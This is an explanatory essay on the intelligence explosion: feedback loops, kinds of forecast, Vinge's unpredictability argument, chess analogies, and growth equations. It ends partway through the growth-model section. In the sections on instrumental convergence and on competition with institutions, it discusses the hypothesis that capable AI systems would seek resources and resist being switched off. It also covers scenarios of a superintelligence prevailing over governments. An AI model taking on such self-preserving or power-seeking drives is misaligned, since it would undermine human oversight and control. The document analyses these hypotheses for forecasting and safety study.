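# Whether the intelligence explosion can be imagined in detail, and how to treat long-run forecasts about transformative AI

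## The intelligence explosion and the kinds of claim made about the future

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which artificial intelligence contributes so much to AI research that AI progress speeds itself up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it as an acceleration in which years of advances happen in months or less. They judged in September 2026 that the gains from automating research had not yet reached the level that would set one off, though newer systems were probably getting close. They left open how to define an explosion precisely enough to detect it. Some writers call an intelligence explosion "the singularity", which in its stricter mathematical sense means a point in time at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity.

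Discussions of the intelligence explosion use several related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), suggested that a superintelligence be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of how intelligent the systems are.

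Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, whether or not an intelligence explosion results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. AI companies already practise recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet achieved it in the narrow sense.

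### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So the machine would also surpass people at designing machines, and could produce a better one than they could. That better machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Later writers, Chalmers among them, often quote the sentence without the proviso.)

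Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. He thought the ultraintelligent machine would be valuable for what it went on to design. This was his answer to an objection of the time, that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a person because having children is a cheaper way to produce human intelligence.

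Chalmers put the argument into numbered premises so that opponents could see which claims they might deny. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that if there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence. Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

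The argument depends mostly on the step to superintelligence, which assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this holds at every generation, intelligence keeps rising until it reaches superintelligence; otherwise the series may stall. Chalmers gives the case of a 10% gain in intelligence that yields only 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, these gains compound to only about 21%, too little for an explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on the size of the returns, which logic alone cannot establish. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats it as a problem about investment, asking how much more cognitive ability a system gains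 by using the ability it has to improve itself.

### Three feedback loops

Good's machine redesigns machines in general, but AI development has several parts, and AI could feed back into each at a different speed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the semiconductor industry's research and design work, and the better chips make AI more capable. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, down to mining the raw materials. The table gives the paper's rough estimates.

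| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

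"Accelerate" here means that each jump in capability arrives sooner than the one before. The room for growth is measured in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software running on it. Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold increase in effective compute with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software improvements alone might allow about four such jumps. They call these estimates very rough and do not account for regulation or war.

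Davidson and colleagues expect developers to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have direct access to their own data and workflows. Chip design would come next and factories last. An explosion might need only the software feedback loop, the software and chip design loops together, or all three. They put the chance of acceleration at about 90% with all three loops running, though this version would take the longest to get going. The chance is close to 50% for the sudden version, which relies on software alone.

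### Forecast, projection, extrapolation and scenario

Suppose someone says: "AI systems will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028." That sentence could be any of four kinds of claim.

- As an extrapolation: "The length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend keeps its form, it reaches projects of several months by mid-2028."
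- As a projection: "If companies keep adding computing power at the 2026 rate, and if training data do not run short, AI systems will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028."
- As a forecast: "There is a 60% chance that AI systems will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028."
- As a scenario: "In May 2028 a company hands its AI agents a four-month research project on a Monday. They finish on the Friday, and the company cancels its summer hiring."

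Only the extrapolation comes from the literature. Chan and colleagues base it on measurements of how long the same tasks take human experts, and they call it tentative. The other three claims, including the 60% figure, are invented.

An extrapolation extends a measured trend beyond the data by assuming that its form stays the same, so a critic needs to give a reason why the trend should bend. A projection states what would follow if certain assumptions held, without claiming that they will. If data run short in 2027, the projection above will no longer apply, but it won't have been refuted. A forecast claims that something will happen, with a stated or implied probability, and others can score the record of a forecaster who makes enough of them. A scenario is a connected account of one possible course of events. It need not carry a probability, so a reader who objects that the company did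 not in fact cancel its hiring has misread it.

In practice, these kinds of claim overlap. Good made a forecast when he called an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century "more probable than not". Chalmers's conclusion is closer to a projection, because it holds only if there are no defeaters. Chan and colleagues also offer something closer to a projection when they calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, because they assume that historical returns to research persist and that no other bottleneck appears. Headlines tend to omit such conditions, which turns a projection into a forecast that nobody made.

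### Five questions that come apart

"Will there be an intelligence explosion?" usually combines at least five questions: whether one will happen, when, how fast it will go, what society will be like during it, and what will follow over the centuries after. People who feel sure about one of these often sound equally sure about the rest, without justification.

Whether an intelligence explosion will happen is a separate question from when. Good (1962) guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and three years later he extended his estimate to the end of the century. Both dates passed without one. This did not weaken the argument about machines that design machines, which contains no dates, but it does count against Good's sense of how hard the first machine would be to build. Chalmers found the argument persuasive but still let "before long" mean "within centuries".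 Yudkowsky, who takes the explosion very seriously, lists its date among the things that people probably cannot know.

How fast an intelligence explosion would proceed is a separate question from whether it would happen, and Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a nuclear reaction. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and any number above 1 means growth. But about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged only after a delay, and without them the figure would have been below 1. The delay limited how fast the reaction could grow, and it doubled every two minutes. If neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that two processes with the same multiplication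 factor can differ a thousandfold in speed because of their delays, which is why the months needed to train a model or the years needed to build a factory matter so much. It is not evidence about AI, and Yudkowsky does not present it as such.

AI researchers can agree that recursive self-improvement is possible and still disagree about much else, including whether it would lead to explosive growth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews contained doubts, on technical grounds, about explosive growth. At least 14 people therefore doubted explosive growth without dismissing recursive self-improvement.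 Most described a similar path from coding assistants to autonomous AI developers, but their predictions diverged after that. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people and did not sample at random, so the counts are a poor guide to opinion in the field as a whole.

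We also can't infer much about life outside the laboratory from the speed of research inside it. Chalmers points out that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, raises other abilities only to the extent that they are correlated with it. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. Anthropic wrote that even if model development became fully automated, it could not predict what that would mean for most people's daily lives. Faster research cannot shorten the decades needed to observe a drug's long-term effects, or bring an election forward. Society could also change enormously without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy run on software copies of human brains, in which the economy doubles in size within months although no mind in it is smarter than a person.

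Good tried to estimate what the first ultraintelligent machine would be worth over the centuries that followed. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He was confident that the effect would be huge but unsure whether it would be good, since the machine might secure humanity's survival or make humanity redundant.

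The five questions also differ in when anyone could check the answers. No measurement taken by 2030 can test a claim about the year 2500, but a few years of company data would give direct evidence on whether AI progress is speeding itself up. Chan and colleagues list figures that companies could report now, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI systems and the pace of efficiency gains.

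### Four levels of detail

A person can also imagine the same future in more or less detail. The least detailed claims give only the direction of change. An example is "AI progress will speed up once AI does the research," which includes neither the amount of the speedup nor its cause.

A bound is a limit that the outcome has to stay within, and it can be useful even if it is far from what actually happens. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI progress might at most run about 100 times faster than in recent years, with effective compute doubling every day or so. They do not expect that speed, and they give several reasons why the true maximum could be lower.

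A mechanism is an account of what causes what. The three feedback loops are mechanisms, and so is Chan and colleagues' account, in which better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, which produces better AI.

The most detailed claims describe particular events: who does what, where, and in what order. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make custom proteins, some with a 72-hour turnaround, and uses the proteins to build molecular machinery. He introduces the illustration with a warning that any such concrete story adds many extra assumptions.

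Good's paper makes claims at all four levels, but he was noticeably less sure of some than others. He thought the direction was beyond question, and so was the mechanism, as far as the first machine. He even suggested details of that machine, including an artificial neural network whose parts might communicate through tiny radio transmitters. About its successors he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", and about society he said only that the change would be "unimaginable". He was least interested in bounds, although they are the only one of the four that can be set without knowing what the later machines are like. Landauer's limit, for example, is a minimum on the energy that ordinary irreversible computing must use, and it applies to a chip no matter who designed it.

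## Whether anyone can foresee what a superhuman intelligence would do

Good declined to guess what principles an ultraintelligent machine would devise. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, generalized this doubt, arguing that once minds smarter than ours drive progress, people can no longer see where it is going. If he was right, nobody can say much in advance about society after an intelligence explosion.

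### Vinge's argument

Vinge came to the problem through fiction, when extrapolating technology in a straightforward way led him to a character he could not write. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence, and the obvious sequel was a story about the first amplified human. He never wrote that sequel, but he once tried something similar, which the editor John Campbell rejected. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the start of Campbell's letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

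In a short piece for *Omni* in January 1983, Vernor Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. He said the prospect already troubled science fiction writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He wrote that a writer setting a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the piece in its *Singularity* entry.

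Ten years later, Vinge returned to these writers in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and he reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed their grandest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable quite soon. Even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, Vinge said that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable".

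His argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can predict the choices of a mind much smarter than their own.
2. After an intelligence explosion, the choices of such minds shape events.
3. So nobody can foresee those events.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He called a human-like mind running a million times faster "weakly" superhuman, and thought most speculation about superintelligence considered only this kind. "Strong" superhumanity would differ from human thought as human thought differs from a dog's. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He still held this view in 2008, when, according to Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he told an interviewer that a goldfish could not understand what he and the interviewer were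 doing that afternoon.

The writers' difficulty is weaker evidence than Vinge thought that nobody can foresee what a superhuman intelligence would do. Forecasters, unlike novelists, don't need characters whose reasons a reader can follow. Campbell may have been right that nobody could write from an amplified human's point of view, but someone might still be able to predict how such a person would affect, for example, the price of steel.

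In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected critics' comments on Vinge's 1993 paper. They objected most often to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson complained that the word had become "a mental block" which kept clever people from thinking past a certain point. He also rejected the goldfish comparison, arguing that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can and so might grasp a higher mind at least in general terms. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim of unknowability, but he thought the credible claim was the milder one that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively harder to understand than past progress. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) found this milder claim hard to object to.

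In *Singularity*, another message to the same list, Vinge (1998) also said that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. He ranked the possibilities by likelihood. He thought the most likely was a very sudden takeoff from a finely distributed computer system. The second most likely, in his view, was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

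### Three schools of singularity thought

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive | The inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others |
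| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make a future that differs in kind from the present | That future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting it would take an equally smart mind | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superintelligence | Good and Yudkowsky |

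The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone predicts what will happen in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event horizon claim implies that they can't make this prediction, because it requires outguessing a smarter mind. The strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the curve is wrong, because smarter designers would make progress faster than the old trend. Vinge also used a trend, basing his expected date for superhuman intelligence largely on the growth of computer hardware, but he was consistent because he didn't extend the trend past that date.

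Yudkowsky states the strong event horizon claim using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument is that a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, and that the future after superhuman intelligence is therefore absolutely unpredictable. The premise is close to true, but the conclusion does not follow from it.

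### Predicting the win without the moves

Chess players have ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives a prediction of the result. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* sets out the standard version, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal players have D = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99.

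*The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) compared the Elo formula with 1.54 million games that the international chess federation rated between 2007 and 2010. In the 836 games where one player led by exactly 400 points, the stronger players scored 88.2%. With leads of 700 to 900 points, they typically scored between 98% and 100%. Over much of the range, stronger players did slightly worse than the formula predicts, as if their lead were about five-sixths of its nominal size, but the curve had the predicted shape.

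A spectator who barely knows the rules can therefore look up two players' ratings and predict the winner almost every time if the gap is big enough, but can't predict the moves. As the gap widens, the result gets easier to predict, but the stronger player's moves don't, and they may well get harder.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why we cannot predict a superhuman intelligence's exact moves. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would play, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. Someone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict its moves exactly. The principle applies only where nobody can play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn the best move in every position, and no machine can then outplay them.

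Running Deep Blue's program by hand would technically get around the principle, but it would take too long to help a forecaster. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second with pencil and paper would need over a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its calculation.

The principle is also too weak to support Vinge's argument. It rules out predicting every move, but the argument requires something closer to being unable to predict any. When Deep Blue's queen is under attack and has only one safe square, a beginner can guess that it will move there. Someone who guessed most of Deep Blue's moves in a game might still lose badly because of the few they didn't foresee.

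As a mind gets more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of how they will turn out. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty". *Vingean uncertainty* makes the idea precise by comparing the chess computer Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each of them 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. Your predictions for any single turn are therefore the same for both machines, but you expect Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose.

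The difference shows when a machine makes a move you thought unlikely. If RandomBlue makes a move that looks terrible, it has probably picked a bad move at random, and your chances of winning have gone up. The same move from Deep Blue should lower your estimate of your chances, because Deep Blue has probably found something you missed. You know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to winning, and no list of move probabilities can capture that. A being with unlimited computing power could work out the likely outcome from the move probabilities alone, because it could follow every line of play to the end.

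The same is true of people. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he knows the car will reach the airport, and he would know this even if the friend lived in another part of the city. To predict the destination, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

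### Where chess stops being a guide

The airport prediction depends on knowing the driver's goal, and predictions about Deep Blue depend on knowing the machine's. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue to win at chess, and the rules define a win. Nobody can look up the goal of a future superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the critics Vinge answered in 1998, thought forecasters might solve this problem by asking what values its makers would be likely to give it, since a powerful enough system would reshape the world to fit those values. He set aside the case where the makers make a serious mistake. He added that knowing the goal might not be enough. If a superintelligence had the goal of maximising pleasure, its makers might be quite unable to work out what arrangement of matter would achieve it.

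Chess also has fixed rules and three possible results. Outside a game, one side can win by changing the rules or finding a move nobody had listed, and some contests have no agreed result at all. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the Vietnam War as an example. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, brought in young quantitative analysts known as the Whiz Kids. They reasoned carefully, but the outcome was catastrophic, in part because they had no reliable way to measure progress. The analysts were only clever people, so their failure is slight evidence about minds far beyond them. It is better evidence about observers' ability to forecast such contests, because predicting that the smarter side will win means little if nobody can say what counts as winning a war over legitimacy.

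A normal chess game also starts with equal forces, while a conflict between an AI system and human institutions might not. Chess games played at odds, where one side starts with fewer pieces, show that extra material can make up for a great deal of skill. The blogger titotal describes playing such games against the engine Stockfish in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. With a rating of about 1100, titotal had roughly a one-in-a-million chance in an even game, according to the Elo formula, but won about 2% of the time when Stockfish started without a rook.

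Even experts find it hard to know beforehand how much skill extra material makes up for. Stockfish had no training in playing from behind, but several programmers, working separately from the main project behind another engine, Leela, have adapted Leela specially for odds games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, lost 14–2 to a version that started without a knight. He then lost 9.5–4.5 to one that started without a rook, and Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, writes that Nakamura had expected the bigger handicap to help him more. Fast games favour the machine, but the advantage of extra material is shrinking in slow games too. In November 2025, 19 strong players met in Jerusalem for games lasting hours, most of them with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) says that for decades nobody doubted a master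 could win with such a lead, but that a win is no longer guaranteed. Some handicaps still work. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that strong grandmasters can beat Leela at fast chess when it gives up its queen for the opponent's knight, though typical ones cannot.

People watching chess played with a handicap know the goal, the rules and the size of the handicap, and can learn from thousands of ordinary games, but they still misjudge the result. Someone predicting whether a superintelligence could get its way against governments that own nearly everything has none of these advantages. Chess ratings predict results well because both players have a record, and no superintelligence has one.

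### Limits, incentives and competition

Vinge's other premise, that the choices of superhuman minds shape events after an intelligence explosion, is surely true in part. Events would also depend on facts that constrain any agent, however clever, and a forecaster can reason from those facts without predicting anyone's choices.

Physical limits support the firmest forecasts, and we can apply them without knowing who will be acting or why. If nothing travels faster than light, a superintelligence that appears in 2030 cannot have affected anything more than 70 light years away by 2100. Energy gives a tighter limit. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled every year, it would exceed all of that sunlight in a little over 13 years, and by then growth would have to slow down, move into space or draw on another source, such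 as fusion.

Limits on prediction apply even to superintelligences. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing among disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks in 12 bounces. Nobody can measure the ball's position to within less than an atom's width, so no intelligence can predict the thirteenth bounce. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that much of the world is like this, so far-sighted planning brings a smaller advantage in politics or business than in chess. The weak point of this argument is that an agent doesn't have to predict the ball's path if it can keep correcting it, just as pilots can land a plane without forecasting each gust of wind.

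Vinge also objected in his 1998 reply that some barriers people think are immutable may be misconceptions. That could be true of any particular limit, but it is a poor reason to expect it to be true of all of them.

Incentives constrain a superhuman intelligence less tightly, but they are a better guide to its behaviour. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, money or computing power, and most are harder to reach if the system is switched off. So a capable system would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, whether its final aim was to cure malaria or to collect stamps. Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence". Yudkowsky compares it to finding a giant alien machine that contains superconducting cables. An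 engineer could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

If the argument is right, a forecaster can partly predict what a mind will aim at along the way, as one already can with a chess player. How much the argument helps is disputed. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested it with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asking which choices would be more likely to be rational if an agent's desires were drawn at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, that keep the agent's present desires intact and that leave more options open later. He did not find a general bias towards self-preservation or acquiring resources. Developers also do not pick goals at random. They train systems for particular purposes, which could make power-seeking either rarer or more common than a random draw would. The claim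 that most goals call for resources and survival is plausible for agents with large, open-ended aims, but it is a much weaker guide to a system that wants to finish a translation and stop.

We can predict some effects of competition without assuming what anyone ultimately wants. If many firms sell the same thing, the price falls towards the cost of making it, because firms that charge more lose their customers. Vinge himself reasoned this way in the 1993 paper. He predicted that laws against superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else built them first, because each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages. He also expected machines bound by strict safety rules to be less capable than unrestricted ones, and to lose out to them. These forecasts cover how superhuman minds will arise and which of them will prosper, and he made them without guessing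 what any of those minds would think.

Competition no longer helps predict behaviour if one side wins outright, because a system or government with no rivals could run the economy wastefully for a thousand years. Bostrom thought in 1998 that economic reasoning would predict the behaviour of competing superintelligences, but suspected that there might not be more than one. Governments can also agree to restrain competition, as they have with some kinds of weapon.

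### The Age of Em

In 1998 Hanson replied to Vinge's image of a wall by saying that the view ahead fades into fog, as it always has. He later tried to show how far into the fog one could see. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of "ems", short for emulations. To make one, engineers would scan a particular person's brain and simulate what each cell does on a computer. The em would think and feel as that person did. Ems were the basis of the model that Yudkowsky used as his example of enormous change without any mind smarter than a person.

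Hanson makes a few strong assumptions, then uses textbook results from economics, physics, psychology and other fields to work out what follows. He assumes that emulations arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, that engineers can copy them and speed them up but can barely redesign them, and that the world is competitive, with little effective regulation. Because emulations have human minds, he can use what social scientists know about humans. He describes only the first era of emulations, which might last one or two calendar years.

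Some of the results are very specific. Hanson expects wages to fall to about the cost of the computer and electricity needed to run an em. Today a shortage of good lawyers raises lawyers' pay, and training more of them takes years. An employer in the em world could copy a good lawyer in an afternoon, so no skill would stay scarce enough to keep wages up. Because copying would be so easy, he also expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people, those whose copies turned out to be the most productive.

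He also expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities, because the speed of light limits how quickly they can communicate. A typical em in the book thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. A signal takes at least a thousandth of a second to reach someone 150 kilometres away and return. No human would notice that delay, but to the em it feels like a full second, long enough to disrupt a conversation, so ems who work together will want their computers close together.

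Reviewers disputed both Hanson's assumptions and his conclusions. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought Hanson's future was not strange enough. He argued that competition fierce enough to fill the world with tireless copies of a few hundred people should also reward anyone who finds a way to alter those copies, until little that was human remained. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, argued that owners would select for extreme docility and end up with something like a slave society, whereas Hanson's ems have a good deal in common with present-day workers. Both critics reason from competition, as Hanson does, but they arrive at different societies. This suggests that competition does constrain what the future could look like, but not enough to determine what daily life would be like.

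The evidence so far goes against the assumption that emulations come first. Companies built the leading AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks on data, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The book's projection depends on a condition that may never be met, but parts of its reasoning still apply. The argument about wages holds for any workers that are cheap to copy, which would include an AI system that can do a lawyer's job.

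Hanson avoids Vinge's first premise by keeping his minds human. An em that thinks a thousand times faster than a person is what Vinge called weakly superhuman, but Vinge thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. *The Age of Em* therefore shows that people can think in detail about a world of very fast, very numerous human minds, but not whether they can do the same for minds different in kind from ours.

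### A century of change in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse tried a simpler exercise in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask the reader to imagine that people had made all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 in the first ten years.

Every interval shrinks to a tenth of its length. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about eight months later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. If political events speed up as well, the Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, which took 13 days, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has to fit the same meetings, second thoughts and exchange of letters into that time.

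This lets a reader picture the strain on people who still think at the old speed, which a growth rate does not convey. Parliaments would meet and elections would be held only as often as before, while ten times as much happened in between. A country that took four years to pass a law on a new technology would have lived through forty years' worth of change by the time the law took effect. This is a claim about human institutions, which people know a lot about. Vinge's argument does not apply to it, because MacAskill and Moorhouse say nothing about what any superintelligence would choose.

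But the exercise takes its examples from a century the reader already knows, which makes the compressed decade feel much better known than it is. Someone given the same exercise in 1925, before anyone had discovered the neutron, would have learned that a hundred years of discoveries were about to arrive in ten, and perhaps that governments would be overwhelmed. They could not have learned that one of the discoveries would be a bomb that destroys a city. A reader in 2026 is in the same position regarding the next century.

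Using the past as the model also builds in assumptions that may not hold. Everything in the exercise speeds up by the same factor. In practice, mathematics and software could advance much faster while drug trials took nearly as long as they do now. The order of discoveries would then change, and a dangerous technology might arrive well before or well after the defence against it. The mix of beneficial and destructive inventions could also differ from the twentieth century's. The exercise also assumes that humans still make the decisions. Kennedy has 31 hours because no machine is advising him or deciding in his place. If AI systems take over much of the deciding, human slowness will matter less, and the outcome will depend more on the choices of minds that nobody can predict.

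### Which kinds of claim survive

Vinge's argument hardly weakens bounds on what a superhuman intelligence could do, because a bound that rests on well-tested physics does not depend on anyone's choices. A smarter mind may reach a limit sooner or show that people had misjudged it. But most such bounds are loose, and a limit of thirteen doublings in energy use, for example, allows for nearly any society one can imagine.

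We can predict the direction of a change when we know what is driving it. It is reasonable to expect that AI systems competing for customers will get cheaper, and that a highly capable system with an ambitious goal will get closer to achieving it. Whether people will be better or worse off is also a question of direction, but physics and economics don't settle it, because it depends on the goals of the most powerful systems and their owners.

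Reasoning from a mechanism works as long as the mechanism's parts stay in place. The claim that cheap copies of a worker push down that worker's wage should hold for both human and superhuman minds, provided there is still a labour market. Similarly, we can safely reason about the feedback loops in AI research while research still consists of training models, running experiments and building chips. But a superintelligence could find a quite different way to make progress, and an account of today's loops would then describe only how it got started.

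Vinge was mostly right that no one can foresee particular events once superhuman systems make the important decisions. Predicting who will do what in which month would be like naming Deep Blue's thirtieth move before the game begins. Before then, however, people will decide whether to build such systems, how fast and under what rules, and those decisions are only as hard to forecast as politics and business usually are.

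## How growth models turn a trend into an explosion

How fast an intelligence explosion would go depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the research that improves it. Most attempts to put a number on that strength start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of AI systems on some scale, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the initial pace. The exponent r is the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast.

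If r is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research, and A grows in a straight line. If r is between 0 and 1, progress speeds up, but by a smaller percentage than A grows, so A's percentage growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, the percentage rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the date is a singularity in the strict sense.

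Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year, which makes the middle curve double annually.

| Time | r = 0.9 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.95 | 2.0 | 2.05 |
| 5 years | 20 | 32 | 70 |
| 10 years | 190 | 1,000 | 130,000 |
| Date at which A becomes infinite | None | None | About 14.4 years |

With r = 1.1, the first doubling takes a little under a year, and each later doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Because the times shrink by the same proportion at each step, infinitely many doublings fit into 14.4 years. With r = 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so A keeps growing but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

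After one year the highest and lowest curves are only 5% apart. A company that could measure A to within 10% would be doing very well, and it still couldn't tell which curve it was on. Measuring the growth rate would help little, because it changes by only about 7%, up or down, over the first year. Yet a small difference in r greatly changes the date of the singularity, which comes after 29 years at r = 1.05 and after 7 at r = 1.2. Someone extrapolating from the first year's data could therefore fit any of the three curves, even though they lead to very different outcomes.

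### Where the exponent comes from

Since the first year of a trend says so little about r, researchers try to work it out from what they know about research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation, which belongs to a line of work that includes a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. It starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

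dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding. Researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. If β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers makes ever smaller percentage gains.

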